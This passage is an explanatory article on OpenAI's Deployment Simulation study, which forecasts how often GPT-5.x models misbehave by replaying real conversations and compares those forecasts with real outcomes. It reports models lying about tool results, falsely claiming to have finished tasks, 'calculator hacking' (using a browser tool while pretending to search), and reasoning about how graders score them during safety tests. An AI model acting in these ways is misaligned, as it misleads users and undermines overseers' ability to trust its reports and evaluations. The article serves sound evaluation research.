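4. The researchers add any important new kinds to the list, fix a grader prompt for each category, and measure how often each occurs. That rate is the forecast for the new model.
5. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with it and compare the forecast with the outcome.

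The audit in the third step serves some of the same purposes as open-ended probing, and the fixed grader prompts in the fourth step resemble a standing test suite. The last step matters most for judging the method because it can show that a forecast was wrong.

Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, released between August 2025 and March 2026. They used only conversations whose users let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Of the 20 categories they tracked, 11 cover disallowed or harmful content, such as hate and emotional reliance. The other nine include lying about what a tool returned, falsely claiming to have finished a task, and inventing facts.

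The team committed to its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before seeing the outcomes. It filed the first set on 6 March 2026, before release. After release, it made the simulation more realistic and filed a revised set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The revised set came too late to inform the release decision. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

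After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing Deployment Simulation with. One figure put GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7, and the forecasts based on OpenAI's older tests contained an error. Both corrections made Deployment Simulation look worse, but the researchers published the results from before and after, which makes their account more trustworthy than most of what developers publish about their own tests.

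### A direct test of a standing suite

The study includes a rare test of whether a suite's scores track real use. The researchers used Challenging Prompts, a suite OpenAI built from real conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and checked whether a rise or fall in its failure rate between two models matched what happened in real conversations. The suite covers nine of the 20 categories, so three upgrades gave 27 comparisons.

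In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Challenging Prompts got the direction right in 7 of the 13, about as often as a coin would, and Deployment Simulation got it right in 12. These are the six that the suite got wrong:

| Category and upgrade | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Failures per 100,000 real replies | Simulated rate per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 0% to 0% | 0.1 to 2.0 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
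| Extremism, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 0% to 0% | 2.0 to 0.8 | 1.9 to 1.3 |
| Extremism, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0% to 0% | 0.8 to 4.6 | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 1.8% to 4.1% | 35.2 to 19.7 | 26.1 to 14.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 2.1% to 2.9% | 24.9 to 15.9 | 26.2 to 15.9 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 6.6% to 3.9% | 53.0 to 88.7 | 56.2 to 37.8 |

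Half of the errors come from extremism, where every model had a perfect score on the suite. The rate in real use rose, fell and rose again while the suite score stayed the same, as happens when a suite is saturated. Rates this low are based on a handful of replies, so the exact multiples are uncertain. On violent wrongdoing, the suite's scores had room to change, but they moved in the wrong direction.

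The 12-to-7 result is weaker evidence than it appears. The simulation was right and the suite wrong in five cases, and the reverse never happened. If the two were equally accurate, a split this one-sided would still occur about 6% of the time. Three of those five cases are the extremism ties, which the researchers count as errors for the suite. The result also covers only large changes, and a developer can't know which changes are large until after release. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and the suite 16. On the 14 smaller changes, the suite did slightly better (9 against 8), and neither was much better than guessing.

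Challenging Prompts may still be a good test of how a model handles hard cases, but OpenAI never designed it to predict the rate of bad replies in real use. Readers of a system card naturally take a higher score to mean fewer bad replies. For this suite, that inference was little better than chance, even when the real change was large.

### Where the forecasts failed

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across 60 pairs of category and release. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast of 15 or 6.67 is off by this much. Forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but anyone who knew last year's rates could reproduce much of that correlation, because some categories are always far more common than others.

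The researchers therefore set a harder test and asked whether the simulation beats the assumption that nothing will change, so that GPT-5.4 simply repeats GPT-5.2's rates. They scored each forecast by how surprising it makes the outcome. If *N* is the number of sampled replies, *K* the number that fall into a category and *p* the forecast rate, the score is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

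and lower is better. For each category they subtracted the score of the no-change forecast from the simulation's score, then averaged the 20 differences. If neither method were better, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. So they worked out the average for every possible combination of signs, and counted how often it favoured the simulation at least as much as the real one did. The answer was 66% of the time (p = 0.66), which is no support at all for the simulation. It was closer than the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was slightly worse.

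The no-change forecast did well because many rates barely changed. Where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation had the smaller error in 8 of 11 categories, and elsewhere in only 3 of 9. The individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 were very uneven:

| Replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
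| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is impressive, because OpenAI could have known before release that the rate would more than triple. But a developer relying on the table would also have expected three problems to shrink that grew instead.

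The simulation did better against forecasts made from Challenging Prompts scores, beating them in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers had planned this test in advance, but they corrected the inputs after seeing the outcomes, so they say the result shouldn't count as confirmation.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment. Because the user messages were real, any remaining gap had to come from the simulated conditions. These conditions caused most of the largest errors. With perfect conditions, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that they had been generating replies through a different system from the one that serves users, and say they have since fixed this. Only forecasts for later models will show whether the fix removes the large errors.

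Rates in real use also change over time. The researchers tracked weekly rates and found that the median variation during one model's deployment was greater than the median change from one model to the next. The change between models was larger only for the most variable categories. OpenAI adjusts system prompts and other settings after release, which probably explains some of the variation, and the mix of conversations also shifts. A difference between two models' real rates may therefore partly reflect when they were measured. This variation also limits any test before release, since a forecast that is accurate for the first two weeks could be wrong by the second month.

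### Calculator hacking, from discovery to category

The biggest miss in the table was calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched the web. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, in November 2025, and is the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT conversations from the period they studied. A human tester would be unlikely to think of it in advance, and it does little visible harm because the answer may well be right.

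When the researchers later ran their automated audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, it found the behaviour, so they conclude that OpenAI could have caught it before release. They also defined the behaviour and added a grader for it, making it one of the 20 tracked categories. A tester's finding goes through the same steps, except that here nobody had to build a set of prompts, because the grader can run on any later conversations.

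The forecast then failed on this category. It put calculator hacking at 1.7 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, down from GPT-5.2's 11.0, but the real rate was 35.2. Because of this 21-fold error, OpenAI would have thought an old problem was nearly gone when it had become three times as common. The likely cause is again the simulated conditions, which especially affect behaviours that involve misusing a tool. A standing test built from a known failure can still miss it if the failure doesn't occur under the test's conditions.

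The audit's record on unknown failures consists of this one case. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and an audit of some 700,000 real conversations found none. A failure at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. The researchers assumed that the audit always detects anything that occurs at least 10 times. It would have detected calculator hacking, which was fairly common, but whether it would detect a subtle kind of deception that occurred ten times in 700,000 is unknown. Sycophancy isn't among the 20 categories, though one covers replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, perhaps the most dangerous form of sycophancy.

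### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make a suite misleading even if its cases are well chosen. If a new model is better than the old one at spotting tests, its score may rise even though it treats users no better.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being evaluated in three ways. First, they had a separate copy of the model classify a finished transcript as real use or an evaluation. Second, they used a monitor to find explicit statements in the model's chain of thought that it was undergoing an alignment evaluation. Third, they used another monitor to detect "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone will check or score the work.

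| | Real use | Deployment Simulation | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript classified as an evaluation | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9 to 100% |
| Chain of thought mentions an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2 to 26.8% (alignment tests) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84 to 76% |

The near-perfect recognition of traditional tests is less alarming than it looks because the detector was answering a direct question, and its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or requests to produce a file with a particular name. Some of the tests were also maths and coding benchmarks, where a model has little reason to behave differently even if it recognises the test.

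The other two rows are more worrying because nobody asked the model to metagame in those tests. In one test of whether the model would sabotage safety work, the monitor found metagaming in 96% of runs. The monitor also rated how much this reasoning influenced the model's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 50.5 for tests of scheming and 72.7 for tests of cheating, compared with 0.08 in real use. The ratings are only approximate because they come from a language model reading another model's reasoning, but the gap is very large.

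These figures don't apply directly to the suites that developers build from chat failures. The traditional evaluations in the study were for scheming, cheating, coding and maths. Challenging Prompts consists of real conversations, and OpenAI says that tests it draws from real traffic don't have this problem. Prompts that a language model generates from a tester's seed may have it, because hundreds of similar questions with a neat trap in each may look nothing like what users write. A developer could easily check by mixing its suite with real conversations and asking the model to tell them apart.

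Agents are the hardest case because their work depends on files, websites and other systems that keep changing. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses, working from about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a judge model shown a real session and a simulated one mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, after the researchers gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access. They had refined the prompts for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, and the judge was GPT-5.4, so a stronger model might still tell the sessions apart.

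### How quickly old conversations lose their value

The same researchers also tested forecasts based on older data. They replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from these conversations missed the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent conversations.

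This result separates the effect of changing use from the effect of selecting prompts for past failures. Nobody selected the WildChat sample for failures, so the extra error comes from changes in what people ask and from differences between WildChat's volunteers and ChatGPT's users. For ordinary chat, two or three years of such change made forecasts worse but still useful. Forecasts based on WildChat identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time. Replaying WildChat conversations also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use, though the conversations predate the behaviour by more than a year. A developer's old random samples may therefore stay informative for longer than its old lists of failures.

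The loss was greater where use had changed most. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) single out the six categories most related to tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. They report errors about 37 times as large in these as in the remaining categories. The size of that gap is doubtful, because they also report an average error of 3.6 times across all the misalignment categories, and these six make up most of them. The direction is plausible, though, because two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% are a single greeting.

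Sheahan and Carroll also used the collection to compare 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 judged each model's replies to 10,000 prompts and marked anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of those 11 models in the same order.

The striking agreement between scores from old, casual chats and from Petri's simulated crises could mean that models which behave well in such chats also behave well under pressure. Sheahan and Carroll suggest a more cautious reading, though they don't know which is right. In their reading, common faults such as invented facts and poorly judged refusals drive both scores, so Petri's overall score is a weaker measure of rare, dangerous behaviour than its scenarios suggest. That would be a reason for developers to report Petri's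 scores for separate traits as well as the total.

### What replay can't reach

OpenAI estimates that its method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The rule of three gives the same kind of limit. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025 had one conversation a week, that failure would have happened about 50 times a week. That might be tolerable for a wrong date, but not for help with a biological weapon.

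Developers can learn more from a sample of a given size by including risky conversations more often than they occur in real use. Suppose a developer replays conversations about dangerous chemistry at 100 times their share of real use, then counts each failure among them as one hundredth of a failure. The developer still gets a fair estimate of the overall failure rate and has far more failures to examine. Williams and colleagues propose this for future versions. It works only if the data include some of the risky conversations and the developer can identify them.

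Replay also can't show a new model leading a user gradually in a bad direction over thirty turns, because the new model writes only one reply, to a conversation that an older model has shaped. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from simulating more turns in preliminary experiments. However, the forecast was three times too low for emotional reliance, a category where a single reply might be expected to reveal little. They don't test whether using a single reply caused the error.

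A new model may also have abilities that earlier models lacked. If no earlier model could work unsupervised for a week, old conversations would not include requests for that, so replaying them would have been a poor guide to how OpenAI's long-running model would behave.

The clearest gap in replay testing is its coverage of attackers. Last month's conversations won't include someone with a new jailbreak. An attacker whose first attempt fails will also reword it and try again, while replay gives the model one chance at one message. The study left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, traffic from outside software, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data, and a careful attacker could easily be in one of those groups. OpenAI presents the simulation as a complement to red teaming and adversarial tests. For GPT-6 Astra, it ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in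 addition to its jailbreak tests. Testing for rare and severe failures still requires deliberately written cases, and there is usually no real rate to check their scores against.
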